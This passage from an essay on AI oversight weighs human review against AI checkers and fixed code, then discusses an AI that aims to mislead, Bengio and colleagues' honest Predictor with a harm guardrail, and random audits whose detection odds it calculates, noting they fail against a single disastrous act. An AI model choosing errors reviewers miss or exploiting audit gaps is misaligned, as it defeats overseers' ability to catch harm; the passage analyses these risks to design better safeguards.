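An organization that removes human review will probably replace it with another AI, and AI systems' errors are correlated too. AI systems can also influence each other. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an AI agent that was handling an appeal to restore a video and consulted a second system, which forecast zero risk. The agent took this as confirmation that it had met all the requirements for the appeal, and went ahead with its original plan. A person makes the same mistake when they assume that an action is safe because a system raised no warning.

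Human review can therefore be worth having without being independent, but only if it catches errors that the available AI checkers miss. In Anthropic's test, the human testers caught few such errors, so adding their review to the automated check would have stopped hardly any additional dangerous commands. In the insurance study, however, a person stopped a paper whose flaw the AI reviewers had played down.

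Simple, fixed code can do some checks instead of a person or an AI. In Zhu and colleagues' smaller experiment, 35% of runs failed with fixed code and no human checkpoints, compared with 45% with human checkpoints and no fixed code. The difference could be chance, but it gives no reason to prefer a person for checks that fixed code can do.

### An AI that aims to mislead

The errors discussed so far are ordinary mistakes. An AI that aims to mislead could choose errors that its reviewer won't notice, which would defeat premises 3 and 4 together.

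Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to prevent this by changing how developers train the AI. Their Predictor, the core of Scientist AI, estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed this" from "this is so", and its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers, including whether they please people. This should remove the pressure to make errors that raters overlook. A guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would increase the probability of harm too much.

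The Predictor could cause serious harm despite the guardrail only if it underestimated danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce such a Predictor, assuming that dangerous Predictors are rare to begin with and that nothing in training favours them. They specify what the training must achieve but haven't yet built the complete system.

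The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also measures safety against the best conclusion the training data support, which may itself be wrong. If those data omit a hazard, both an honest Predictor and scientists who rely on the same literature can underestimate it. Honesty would therefore remove the most dangerous kind of correlation but leave the correlation caused by shared difficulty and shared input. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends supplementing the Predictor with different, "partially independent controls".

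Even if nobody can establish that an AI is honest, reviewers can make their checks hard to predict. Suppose they audit a random 5% of an AI's actions against original records, and an audit exposes a harmful action 80% of the time. Each harmful action then has a 96% chance of going undetected. An AI that takes 100 harmful actions has less than a 2% chance of avoiding detection every time (0.96^100), provided that it can't tell which actions reviewers will audit. Random audits work well against repeated sabotage but poorly against a single disastrous act. A fixed limit on what the AI can do, like the interlock on Shneiderman's pain-relief device, offers more protection against such an act because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing.
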